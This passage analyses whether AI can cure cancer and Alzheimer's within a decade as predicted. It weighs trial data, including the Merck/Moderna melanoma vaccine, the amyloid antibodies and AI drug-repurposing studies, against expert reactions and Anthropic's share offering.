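*Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports the full Phase III results, which Merck and Moderna released on 22 October. The trial enrolled 1,137 people who were at high risk of relapse after surgeons had completely removed their melanomas. All of them received Keytruda, two thirds with the vaccine and the rest with a placebo. The table also includes the five-year result of a smaller Phase IIb trial, as reported by Epocrates.

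| Result | Vaccine and Keytruda | Keytruda alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive without a recurrence after two years | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| Alive without spread to distant organs after two years | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Severe side effects of treatment | 14.2% | 13.4% |
| Phase IIb: no recurrence after five years | 68.8% | 49.1% |

The vaccine spared about 12 of every 100 patients a relapse or death within two years. Another 70 would have avoided both on Keytruda alone, and 18 relapsed or died despite the vaccine. The two groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still receiving their doses. After that, the risk of relapse or death was 58 percent lower in the vaccine group. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because it leaves out everyone who had relapsed by then. The companies don't yet know whether vaccinated patients live longer.

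Transformer calls it "a huge stretch" to cite the trial as proof that AI is now discovering cancer vaccines, as many people in Silicon Valley did. Machine learning helped to choose the mutations, a job that people could hardly do by hand for each patient. It did not supply the idea of a cancer vaccine, the mRNA technology or Keytruda. The trial also cannot show how much the algorithm contributed, because nobody received a vaccine with mutations chosen another way. Moderna started testing the vaccine in people in 2017, although Transformer dates the first human trial to 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

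Merck and Moderna expect to launch their melanoma vaccine in 2027, according to KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*. That would be ten years from first volunteer to market, close to the industry's average. But the vaccine supports a more specific prediction Amodei made in 2024, that AI would make it possible to fit treatment to the genome of each person's cancer on a large scale. Doctors could already do this, he wrote, but only with a great deal of time and expertise. An algorithm that chose better mutations to target could improve the vaccine without anyone inventing a new drug, though regulators would have to decide how much new evidence each change requires.

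It is less clear how many other cancers the method will work for. Sunlight leaves melanomas with unusually many mutations, which gives the algorithm more to choose from. Moderna's shares fell sharply after the results came out, partly because, as one analyst put it, "melanoma was supposed to be the best case". Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, expects the vaccine to help in the 19 types of cancer where Keytruda works. Trials in lung, kidney and bladder cancer are under way.

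### Finding tumours earlier

The strongest evidence for AI comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or screening with AI. The AI scored every image for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most images went to one radiologist, and only those with the highest scores went to two.

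Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often aggressive ones that screening missed. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the result suggests that AI screening did not miss more dangerous tumours, even with fewer readings. A longer study would be needed to tell whether fewer women die.

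A blood test called Galleri has a more ambitious aim and has had less success. It looks for fragments of tumour DNA and uses machine learning to recognise the chemical patterns of dozens of cancers, most of which have no screening programme. In a trial of about 142,000 people in England, it found additional cancers, but in February 2026 its maker, Grail, announced that the test had missed its main goal, a significant fall in the number of cancers found at the two most advanced stages. Small tumours release very little DNA, which limits what the algorithm can detect.

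### A treatment idea from a language model

In October 2025, Google and Yale University reported that an AI model had proposed a new idea about treating cancer and that a laboratory test supported it. The model, C2S-Scale, represents a cell as a sentence by listing its genes in order of activity. The researchers wanted a drug that would make tumours display more fragments of their proteins so that the immune system could detect and attack them, but only where the immune system was already sending a weak alarm signal, interferon.

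The team had the model simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs on cells with and without that signal. It picked out silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug that scientists had not linked to this effect. The team tested the drug on human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the model's training data. The drug did nothing on its own and a low dose of interferon did little, but the two together raised the display of fragments by about 50 percent.

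This is a very small example of the sort of reasoning Amodei expects from a virtual biologist. The model found an interaction that testing each drug alone would have missed. But the researchers chose the question, and the result comes from cells in a dish, so it doesn't show that immune cells would kill more of a real tumour or that patients would benefit. Silmitasertib has at least been through early human trials, so researchers already know something about its safety.

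### Whether intelligence is what cancer research lacks

The physician Emilia Javorsky thinks the AI companies have misunderstood the problem. She directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, so she too has a stake in the answer. Her March essay, *AI vs Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026), argues that AI can help with cancer but that waiting for a superintelligence to cure it is a mistake. For each obstacle, Javorsky asks whether a lack of intelligence causes it. If it does, she asks whether today's AI could already remove it. If it doesn't, she asks what the real cause is.

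She finds that the main limits on progress against cancer are poor data, regulation and incentives, along with the complexity of biology. The *AI vs Cancer summary* cites earlier promises that came to little, including those of IBM's Watson and Google's longevity company Calico. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project meant to advise doctors on treatment, then shelved it without using it on patients.

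The American cancer death rate has fallen by a third since 1991, which contradicts the summary's claim that cancer mortality has stayed largely flat while biomedical knowledge has grown exponentially. The cause of the decline is better evidence for her case, because much of the decline came from people giving up cigarettes.

Her point about incentives is the hardest for Amodei to answer. In 2012, researchers noticed that aspirin seemed to help bowel cancer patients whose tumours had a particular mutation. A Scandinavian trial confirmed in 2025 that a small daily dose roughly halved the risk of recurrence in patients with mutations of this kind. Proof took 13 years, even though aspirin is one of the world's cheapest and best-known drugs. No company stood to earn much from the answer, so public and charitable funds had to pay for the trial. An AI could have spotted the link sooner, but the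 trial would still have needed funding.

Amodei and Javorsky disagree less about data and regulation than they seem to. Amodei names both as limits, and Javorsky favours using AI in drug development, in trials and against medical bureaucracy. They disagree about whether a far more capable system could overcome the limits that remain.

Amodei's prediction is more likely to hold for cancer than for most chronic diseases. Surgeons routinely remove tumours, so researchers have tissue to study. Benzinga reports that Fidji Simo's optimism rests on decades of tissue samples, scans and patient records. The best-known public collection, the Cancer Genome Atlas, covers more than 11,000 patients and 33 types of cancer. A few hundred patients per type is plenty for finding common mutations, but not for predicting how each patient will respond to a drug.

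Cancer researchers can also learn sooner whether a treatment works. In the melanoma trial, 30 percent of the patients on Keytruda alone relapsed or died within two years, whereas about 1 percent of people in an osteoporosis trial break a bone each year. By the formula used for fractures, a trial needs about 105 relapses or deaths to detect a 42 percent reduction in risk. At the melanoma trial's rates, its 1,137 patients would have had about 250 relapses or deaths in two years. Merck had scheduled the main result for October 2029, but it came more than three years early (Merck, 2026).

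That speed depends on having patients with a high risk of relapse and an endpoint that can be measured without waiting for deaths. Some breast cancers return 15 or 20 years after surgery. A trial can show within a few years that a drug prevents early relapses, but it takes much longer to find out whether the drug cured the women who took it.

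## What faster research could do for Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's researchers lack the tissue samples and quick trial results that help cancer researchers, because the disease damages the brain and the damage starts many years before anyone notices a symptom. In 2024, Amodei was nevertheless optimistic about progress against the disease.

### What Amodei expects

Amodei writes in his essay that Alzheimer's is somehow linked to the protein beta-amyloid. He considers finding the cause "exactly the type of problem that can be solved with better measurement tools", because researchers need to separate one biological effect from many others.

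Amodei's expectation that AI will help explain Alzheimer's follows from his general view that new tools drive progress in biology. He gives no separate reason for expecting that fairly simple treatments could then prevent the disease, and understanding a disease doesn't always lead to a treatment. Scientists found the gene that causes Huntington's disease in 1993, and thirty years later doctors still had no approved drug to slow it.

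Amodei was less careful in November 2026, when he predicted that Alzheimer's will be a relic within a decade but left out his earlier doubt that medicine can undo existing damage. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV, 2026), 7.4 million Americans aged 65 and older have the disease. Patients typically live four to eight years after diagnosis, and some live for twenty. Even if new cases stopped in 2033, many people would still have Alzheimer's in 2036 unless doctors could also repair the damage to their brains.

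### Amyloid, tau and the lost years

Alzheimer's causes about 60 to 80 percent of dementia cases, according to *Current Possible Newer Pharmacological Treatment Options for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Miziak, Pluta and Czuczwar, 2026). Patients' brains contain two kinds of abnormal deposit. One is made of beta-amyloid, a fragment of a larger protein, which clumps into plaques between nerve cells. The other is made of tau, a protein that normally supports the structure inside nerve cells but in Alzheimer's changes chemically and forms tangles there.

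For decades most researchers have worked from the amyloid hypothesis, which *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics* describes as the view that clumping amyloid is the main cause of Alzheimer's. According to the hypothesis, amyloid changes tau, provokes inflammation and eventually kills nerve cells. The best evidence for this comes from rare families with mutations that alter how the body makes amyloid. Family members who inherit one of these mutations usually develop the disease in middle age.

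But these families account for less than 5 percent of cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Natural Products Drug Discovery in Neurodegenerative Therapies* notes that many older people have a lot of amyloid but think normally, and that tau and the loss of nerve cells match the symptoms more closely. Both observations could be true if amyloid starts the disease and something else makes it progress. In the affected families, scans detect amyloid about 15 years before symptoms, so a drug that removes amyloid after memory begins to fail may come too late.

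Doctors can't safely take repeated samples of a living person's brain. Until the early 2000s, they could confirm Alzheimer's only after death, when they could see only the end of the process. Researchers can now inject a radioactive substance that sticks to amyloid or tau and locate the deposits with a PET scanner. They can also take samples of spinal fluid. Neither method shows what individual brain cells are doing.

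The history of the scans partly supports Amodei's faith in measurement, because they corrected a flaw in the trials of one drug but couldn't make the drug work. In two large trials of solanezumab, an antibody against amyloid, about a quarter of the patients with mild disease who had scans turned out to have no amyloid, so the drug had nothing to act on in them. Eli Lilly, the drug's maker, then ran a third trial in 2,129 patients who all had amyloid, and solanezumab failed again.

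Animals are a poor substitute for patients because ordinary mice don't get Alzheimer's. Scientists usually give them human genes with mutations that cause inherited forms of the disease. These mice develop plaques, but most types don't develop tangles or widespread nerve cell death. A drug that clears the plaques can therefore look like a cure in these mice. Miziak and colleagues conclude that human trials generally did not confirm promising laboratory results.

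### Two decades of failed drugs

Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, counted 413 trials from 2002 to 2012, including 83 in Phase III. Regulators approved one of the 244 compounds in those trials, memantine, which eases symptoms for a time without slowing the disease. The often quoted failure rate of 99.6 percent comes from this result. At the industry's average success rate, about 19 of 244 drugs entering Phase I would have reached the market.

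Some of the drugs that failed did what their designers intended. One group of these drugs blocked BACE, an enzyme that helps to cut amyloid from its parent protein. They reduced amyloid, but in several trials patients' thinking became slightly worse. Lilly, Merck and Johnson & Johnson stopped pursuing BACE drugs, and Pfizer left Alzheimer's research altogether, according to *Advances in the treatment of Alzheimer's disease*. *Sustaining Drug Discovery Amid the Limits of Alzheimer's Disease Immunotherapies* lists three terminated Phase III trials of gantenerumab, Roche's antibody against amyloid.

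The BACE drugs failed even though they hit their target, so a program that designs better molecules would not have made them work. Alzheimer's research needs better targets, and choosing targets is where AI has so far helped least.

### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two antibodies that clear plaques finally slowed the disease. The FDA gave full approval to Eisai and Biogen's lecanemab in 2023 and to Lilly's donanemab in 2024. Both are for people with early symptoms. The table shows the results of the main trials on an 18-point scale called CDR-SB, which rates memory, judgment and daily life. A higher score means worse dementia.

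| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |
| Small brain bleeds or related deposits, drug and placebo | 17.3% and 9.0% | 31.4% and 13.6% |

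If patients on placebo declined at a steady rate, those on either drug ended the trial about as impaired as the placebo patients had been five months earlier. Most of the swelling and bleeding caused no symptoms, but investigators attributed three deaths in the donanemab trial to the treatment.

Eli Lilly (2023) announced that donanemab slowed decline by 35 percent, a larger effect. The company used a different scale, though, and measured the effect in patients with less tau in their brains, whom it had chosen in advance as its main group. Among them, 47 percent did not get worse in the first year, compared with 29 percent on placebo. The better result in people with less tau fits the idea that earlier treatment works better.

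In April 2026 a review by Cochrane, an international organisation that pools medical trials, called the effect of such antibodies on thinking and dementia severity "trivial". It found that removing amyloid did not seem to help patients meaningfully. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs ‘probably’ not effective* (2026) reports that the review covered 17 studies with 20,342 participants. Critics objected that it had averaged seven drugs together. Only two of the 17 studies tested the approved drugs, according to Healthed's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review*.

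An average that includes failed drugs can't show whether lecanemab works, as the critics rightly say, but the approved drugs' own results are modest. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) says that clinicians generally consider a one-point difference on the scale highly meaningful, and neither drug reached it.

The benefit may grow with time. PharmTech (2025) reports that over three years, people who started donanemab early had a 27 percent lower risk of progressing than those who started later. Eisai and Biogen announced in November 2026 that five years of lecanemab had lowered the risk of reaching the next stage by 36 percent. That comparison is weaker because the untreated patients came from other studies. Marshall (2026) reports in *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* that Britain's health service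 had rejected both drugs and that its cost watchdog was still in talks with the makers in July.

### Semaglutide and the results of 2026

Semaglutide seemed promising because people with diabetes who took it, or similar drugs, developed dementia less often. Its maker, Novo Nordisk, tested a tablet form against a placebo for two years in two Phase III trials of about 3,800 people with early Alzheimer's. In November 2025 the company announced that some biomarkers had improved but the disease had not slowed. The ADDF, an American charity that funds Alzheimer's drug research, still saw the trials as a sign that the field was looking beyond amyloid.

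Sabirnetug, an antibody against amyloid from Acumen Pharmaceuticals, failed in a Phase II trial in October 2026. It lowered amyloid but missed the trial's main goal, and Acumen stopped developing it (Walters 2026, *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial*). AR1001, a pill that relaxes blood vessels, also missed its main goal in a one-year Phase III trial with 1,535 patients. Its developer, AriBio, reported a 31 percent slowing among patients who took no other Alzheimer's drug, but a good result in one subgroup of a failed trial can easily be due to chance.

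The most interesting result came from diranersen, a Biogen drug that reduces the brain's production of tau. Doctors inject it into the spinal fluid. In July, *A new sort of Alzheimer's drug shows glimmers of promise* (Mackenzie, 2026) reported that the drug had lowered tau in the brain and slowed some memory loss. By November, after 96 weeks, patients on the lowest dose tested had declined 38 percent less than the original placebo group, up from 26 percent at 76 weeks. The difference between the two groups was 1.09 points, more than either approved antibody achieved.

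*New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) gives several reasons for caution about diranersen. The Phase II trial missed its main goal. Higher doses of an effective drug would be expected to work better, but in this trial they did not. By 96 weeks, the patients also knew they were getting diranersen, and some of the original placebo group had received a dose. Biogen plans to start a Phase III trial in 2027.

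The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer’s Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) counts 158 drugs in 192 trials at the start of 2026, up from 138 drugs a year earlier.

| Phase | Drugs | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 45 | 49 |
| II | 84 | 89 |
| III | 36 | 54 |

Since 2016, the share of Alzheimer's drugs in trials that target amyloid has fallen from a third to about a fifth, while the shares that target tau and inflammation have each risen from 6 percent to roughly a fifth. This wider range of targets makes it more likely that at least one approach is right. But no approved drug acts on the disease before symptoms appear, and Amodei's prediction depends on a drug that does.

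### Blood tests

To test prevention, researchers have to find people who have amyloid but no symptoms. Until recently this required a PET scan or a spinal tap. For Lilly's first prevention trial of solanezumab, researchers scanned 4,486 healthy older people and found raised amyloid in 1,323, or 29 percent.

A blood test can now often show whether someone has amyloid in the brain. As amyloid builds up, small amounts of an altered form of tau, p-tau217, enter the blood. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test based on p-tau217, for people who already have memory problems. In a study of 499 such people, 92 percent of those who tested positive had amyloid, and 97 percent of those who tested negative did not. Fewer than one in five got an unclear result. Roche and Lilly have since developed another p-tau217 test, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara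 el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

Screening volunteers with a blood test first could reduce the number of scans a trial needs. If a trial needs 1,000 healthy people with amyloid, and 29 percent of volunteers have it, researchers would have to scan about 3,400 people. With a blood test that catches 90 percent of those with amyloid and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, they would test about 3,800 people and scan only the 1,300 or so who tested positive. Blood samples are also much easier to collect far from a research hospital.

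*Drug Development Pipeline in Alzheimer's Disease*, from the NEWDIGS research programme at Tufts Medical Center, reports that 57 percent of current trials use biomarkers to decide who can take part and 27 percent use one as a main outcome. Biomarker tests help researchers find volunteers sooner, but they don't make symptoms develop any faster.

### Where researchers have used AI

Several teams have used computers to search existing drugs for an Alzheimer's treatment. Using an existing drug could save years because doctors already know its risks. Of the drugs in the 2026 pipeline, 35 percent are already approved for something else.

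In 2021 Feixiong Cheng's team at the Cleveland Clinic compared more than 1,600 approved drugs with a map of the genes and proteins involved in Alzheimer's. Sildenafil, better known as Viagra, ranked near the top. In insurance records covering 7.2 million Americans, people who took it were 69 percent less likely to receive an Alzheimer's diagnosis over six years. The drug also reduced harmful changes to tau in lab-grown human nerve cells. But people who take Viagra may be healthier than those who don't, or differ from them in other ways. A 2022 study compared patients who took sildenafil for a lung condition with similar patients on another drug and found no difference in dementia risk. Semaglutide also looked promising in health records, but it did not slow Alzheimer's in trials.

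In 2025, a team at the University of California, San Francisco measured how Alzheimer's changes gene activity in different brain cells, then searched 1,300 drugs for ones that shift it in the opposite direction. The team found 25 that did so in several types of cell, ten of them approved for use in people. In the records of 1.4 million older patients, five of the ten seemed to be linked to a lower risk of Alzheimer's. The researchers gave two of these, the cancer drugs letrozole and irinotecan, to mice with both amyloid and tau deposits. The mice's memory improved, but this mouse model has the same limits as others, and irinotecan has harsh side effects.

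One drug suggested by AI has reached a trial in patients. Researchers at Harvard trained a machine-learning program on gene activity in the brains of people who had died at different stages of Alzheimer's and used it to rank 80 drugs. Several arthritis drugs of one type ranked high, including baricitinib. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital then started a trial of baricitinib. The trial is small and has no placebo group, so it can show whether the drug reaches the brain and calms inflammation there, but not whether it slows dementia.

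AI has also found possible subtypes of Alzheimer's. In 2021 Jacob Vogel and colleagues used a program to sort the brain scans of 1,612 people by how tau seemed to spread. It found four patterns, each in 18 to 33 percent of cases, and the same patterns appeared in separate groups of patients. If the patterns are different illnesses, a drug might help one group but show no benefit on average across all patients. No trial has yet chosen treatments based on these patterns.

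Predicting who will decline could be more useful for trials. A model from the University of Cambridge does this using memory tests and a scan of brain structure. In 2024 its developers reported that it correctly identified 82 percent of the people with early problems who went on to develop Alzheimer's within three years, and 81 percent of those who did not. They tested it on American research volunteers and on patients from memory clinics in Britain and Singapore.

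The Cambridge team then applied a version of the model to an old trial of lanabecestat, a BACE drug that AstraZeneca and Lilly had abandoned as ineffective. Among patients who the model predicted would decline slowly, those on the higher dose got worse 46 percent more slowly than those on placebo. The finding may be real, but the team looked for it after the trial had failed, and other BACE drugs had harmed patients' thinking, so only a new trial could show whether lanabecestat helps these patients.

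These projects show that AI can produce plausible ideas from existing data, and that ideas about Alzheimer's cost much less to produce than to test in trials.

### A timetable for prevention

The timetable below assumes that powerful AI exists at the start of 2028, that it immediately identifies a cause of Alzheimer's that a drug can block, and that nothing goes wrong.

| Step | Time | Finished at the start of |
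| --- | --- | --- |
| From target to tested drug candidate | 1 year | 2029 |
| Early human trials | 2 years | 2031 |
| Recruiting healthy people at risk | 1 year | 2032 |
| Waiting to see who develops symptoms | 4 years | 2036 |
| Review by the regulator | 1 year | 2037 |

Designing the candidate in a day would bring approval forward by only a year. The main trial takes five of the nine years, and real prevention trials have taken longer. Lilly's solanezumab trial started in 2014 and had results in 2023. In that trial, 1,169 people received the antibody or a placebo for about four and a half years, and the antibody showed no benefit.

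Lilly is now testing donanemab for prevention. The registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, lists a start date of August 2021 and a date of November 2027 for the main result. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the entry, participants are aged 55 to 80 and researchers can follow them for up to 332 weeks, or more than six years.

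Amodei would reply that a very effective drug needs a shorter trial. A trial of a drug that halves the risk needs about 65 people to develop symptoms, by the formula used for fractures. If 8 percent of the untreated group do so each year, a one-year trial would need about 1,100 volunteers. But that is enough only if the drug protects people from the first day. People who will develop symptoms within a year probably have a lot of damage already, and a drug that stops the process at its source may do little for them. If the benefit takes two years to appear, even a very large one-year trial will miss it.

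An accepted surrogate endpoint would avoid this problem, and Amodei particularly wants one for diseases like Alzheimer's. The table shows how the length of the main trial changes the result.

| Main trial | Recruitment and follow-up | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the pace of the solanezumab trial | 9 years | 2041 |
| At the pace of the donanemab trial | 6¼ years | 2038 |
| As in the timetable | 5 years | 2037 |
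| Surrogate measured after two years | 3 years | 2035 |
| Surrogate measured after one year | 2 years | 2034 |

The FDA has already accepted one surrogate for people with symptoms. In 2021 it gave accelerated approval to Biogen's antibody aducanumab because the drug removed amyloid, although the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit unconvincing. Three of them resigned in protest, and Biogen later gave up the drug. Lecanemab first reached the market the same way in January 2023, but its large trial had shown a benefit by then. Sabirnetug has since become another drug that lowered amyloid without helping patients enough for a trial to detect.

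In 2027, the donanemab trial could strengthen the case for amyloid by showing that removing it from healthy people delays symptoms. But Amodei expects AI to discover what is really going on in the disease. If the answer is something other than amyloid, amyloid scans may not show whether the new drug is working, and researchers will have to validate a different marker. Even on an optimistic schedule, trials could not rely on a marker proposed in 2027 before 2034. By then the drug in the timetable would be halfway through its four years of follow-up.

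Approval in 2037 would fit the timeline in Amodei's 2024 essay, which runs to 2038 if powerful AI arrives in early 2028. It would miss the investor video's November 2036 deadline by a few months, but the drug would just meet that deadline if the work started a year earlier. Neither schedule leaves time for a second attempt, although Amodei writes in the essay that drug development needs "a few tries". Companies could instead test several drugs at once. Running ten trials with 2,200 people each would be expensive but possible. The trials would need 22,000 healthy volunteers with amyloid, and at the rates assumed above, researchers could find them by testing the blood of about 83,000 people.

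Even a successful drug would not end Alzheimer's at once, because people would have to take it before they felt ill. Ron Brookmeyer and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 47 million Americans had early signs of the disease in their brains, though many of them would never develop dementia. Treating everyone with early signs would be practical with a cheap pill, but hardly with an antibody that requires infusions and repeated brain scans.

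Drugs that already exist offer the best chance of preventing any cases of Alzheimer's by 2036. If donanemab succeeds in November 2027, regulators could approve it for healthy people with amyloid by about 2029. Roche is testing trontinemab, a version of gantenerumab that it redesigned to enter the brain more easily, for the same use. Good News For The UK's *NHS trial tests Alzheimer’s drug on healthy adults to prevent symptoms* (2026) reports that Roche's prevention trial is recruiting people aged 55 to 80. Both antibodies were in human trials before Amodei published his essay.

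## How the prediction was received and what it was used to argue

Doctors and drug makers mostly rejected Amodei's dates, though many of them expect a great deal from AI. The loudest reaction followed the investor video of November 2026. Many people learned of it from a post on X that said Amodei had predicted a cure for all four diseases in less than ten years. The post had about 2.45 million views within two days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, gathered many of the replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026). Most of them respond to this blunt version of the prediction and don't address the conditions and doubts in the 2024 essay.

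### Doctors and scientists

Eric Topol, an American cardiologist who writes about AI in medicine, said he wished the prediction would come true but called curing all these diseases in ten years impossible. He also said he was very optimistic about what AI could do for health. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, called it impossible too. Both men were judging whether several of the world's most common diseases could all disappear by 2036. Their comments are compatible with a cure for some cancers, or with research that moves several times as fast as today.

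Other critics expected smaller advances. Rich Law, who replied to Amodei on X, wrote that data exist for less than 1 percent of biology and that AI would probably produce a few better drugs slightly faster. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a precision oncology company, thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as they now do with HIV. That would be an enormous gain for patients, but it would not eliminate cancer.

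Some of the bluntest replies were about mental illness. Marcus called the idea of curing it so quickly "absolute fantasy". Doctors diagnose depression and schizophrenia from what patients say and do, because no blood test or scan can confirm them. Researchers therefore lack a clear target like the one they had with hepatitis C, and they might not agree on what counts as a cure.

After the August post, Transformer interviewed founders of biotechnology companies, who were more hopeful about AI but doubted that it would be enough on its own. Eric Kelsic, the head of Dyno Therapeutics, said that AI would not cure cancer but would "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease. Martin Borch Jensen of Gordian Biotechnology expects AI to get stuck on questions that require data nobody can collect on a large scale. Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit similarly said that progress will depend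 on gathering the most useful observations as well as on cleverness. Amodei would agree, but he expects AI to help make those observations too.

### Drug makers

Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, wrote that the outcome Amodei predicted would be amazing but was "not likely". Ricks is excited about AI but expects progress to be "steady and incremental". He doubted the prediction because scientists still understand very little of biology and because the slowest step is proving in randomised trials that a drug works. Eli Lilly itself waited nine years to learn that solanezumab did not prevent Alzheimer's symptoms.

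Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease* that Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed the AI leaders' projections as "complete BS". Leiden said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies, which analysed 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a viable drug on its own. This is better evidence than a general opinion, because Vertex had tried the technology. But these companies used specialised tools, which are very different from the virtual biologist in Amodei's essay, and rentosertib, now in Phase III, is a partial counterexample to his claim.

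Some critics accept much of Amodei's argument about speed. Rod Wong, a physician who calls himself an "AI bull", believes drug development will become much shorter, but he objects that developers still can't skip steps such as mouse experiments, manufacturing and clinical trials.

Drug developers know better than Amodei how long each step in developing a drug takes, and industry averages support their estimates, but they have no similar advantage in predicting what AI will be able to do in 2030. Few of the replies to his prediction consider how the timetable would change if AI as capable as he describes arrived within a year or two.

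### Supporters and forecasters

Other leaders of AI companies have made similar predictions. Shrivastav reports that Demis Hassabis has said AI could shorten drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks, and that cures for all illnesses might come within the next ten years. His drug company, Isomorphic Labs, has postponed its first human trial by a year. Elon Musk, who replied to Amodei's August post by saying that AI "will do it", has also suggested that everyone could eventually have medical care as good as the American president's.

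According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that AI would make significant strides in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months. People can check that prediction much sooner than Amodei's. Brockman also thinks AI could eventually make death a choice. His colleague Sam Altman suggested in 2025 that 10 gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer. AI data centres worldwide already use an estimated 30 gigawatts, as Transformer points out, though mostly for other purposes.

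| Who | What they expect | By when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, in the investor video | Four diseases become relics | Before November 2036 |
| Hassabis | Possible cures for all illnesses | Within a decade |
| Musk | AI cures most human disease | No date |
| Brockman | Significant strides in biology and health | November 2027 to May 2028 |
| Kirchuk | Advanced cancer becomes a chronic disease | No date |
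| Law | A few better drugs, slightly faster | Within Amodei's decade |
| Ricks | Steady, incremental progress | No date |
| IQVIA Institute | 70 to 80 new medicines a year | 2026–2030 |

Independent forecasts are scarce. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, advised a survey of AI experts. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she writes that most of them generally expect slower progress than AI company leaders do, but she gives no dates or figures. The IQVIA Institute's figure counts new medicines rather than cures and is of little use for predicting what powerful AI might do after 2030.

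According to TechSpot, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, claims that AI researchers have taken up smoking because they are confident AI will cure cancer. If so, they are giving up the benefit of not smoking, which has prevented more American cancer deaths than any treatment, and they are also raising their risk of heart and lung disease.

### Would a cure win the public's trust?

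In the August post, Amodei discussed curing disease in an argument about public opinion. Ma reports that he wrote that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the tech industry and suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought curing cancer would undo decades of distrust, but a marketing campaign could not. In the meantime, he wanted to talk honestly about the risks of AI, believing this was no worse for public trust than ignoring them and perhaps better.

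Polls confirm the distrust. Constantin cites a Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good. AI improved greatly between 2021 and 2026, but that alone has not made people like it. These results don't show how people would react to a cure, though.

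An OpenAI employee replied to Amodei that drug companies constantly deliver medical advances but remain among the least trusted businesses. She said people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy, how they share the gains and who ends up with the power.

Amodei's own example, the drug sofosbuvir, supports her view. In 2019, when sofosbuvir had been on sale for more than five years, the drug industry ranked last of the 25 industries in Gallup's annual poll, and 58 percent of Americans had a negative view of it. One drug could hardly determine an industry's reputation, but sofosbuvir's high price gave people a reason to resent the company that sold the cure. An AI company that cured a cancer and charged a similar price might be resented too.

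Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, also replied to Amodei, arguing that the only way forward was to make AI widely available. His reply addresses people's fear that a few companies will hold all the power. A cure for cancer or Alzheimer's would not relieve that fear.

Gioino thinks Amodei's warnings contribute to public distrust of AI. Airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes, and she argues that talk of AI safety similarly makes the public think of danger. The comparison isn't evidence that the warnings caused the distrust. Also, airlines could stop advertising safety without hiding anything from passengers, who still got a safety briefing on every flight.

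Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology companies at Playground Global, told Transformer that companies that raise huge sums to cure all disease and then fail could be "poisoning the well". Investors and the public might lose faith in more modest projects that would have worked.

### Selling shares with a forecast

Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November with the 42-minute investor video. It had earlier published the founders' letter with its application to list the shares. The letter said AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". It named three of the diseases in the video, as well as rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, but left out mental illness.

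On 19 November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026). This valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Shortly before trading began, Amodei told the audience in New York about the treatment that had come too late for his father.

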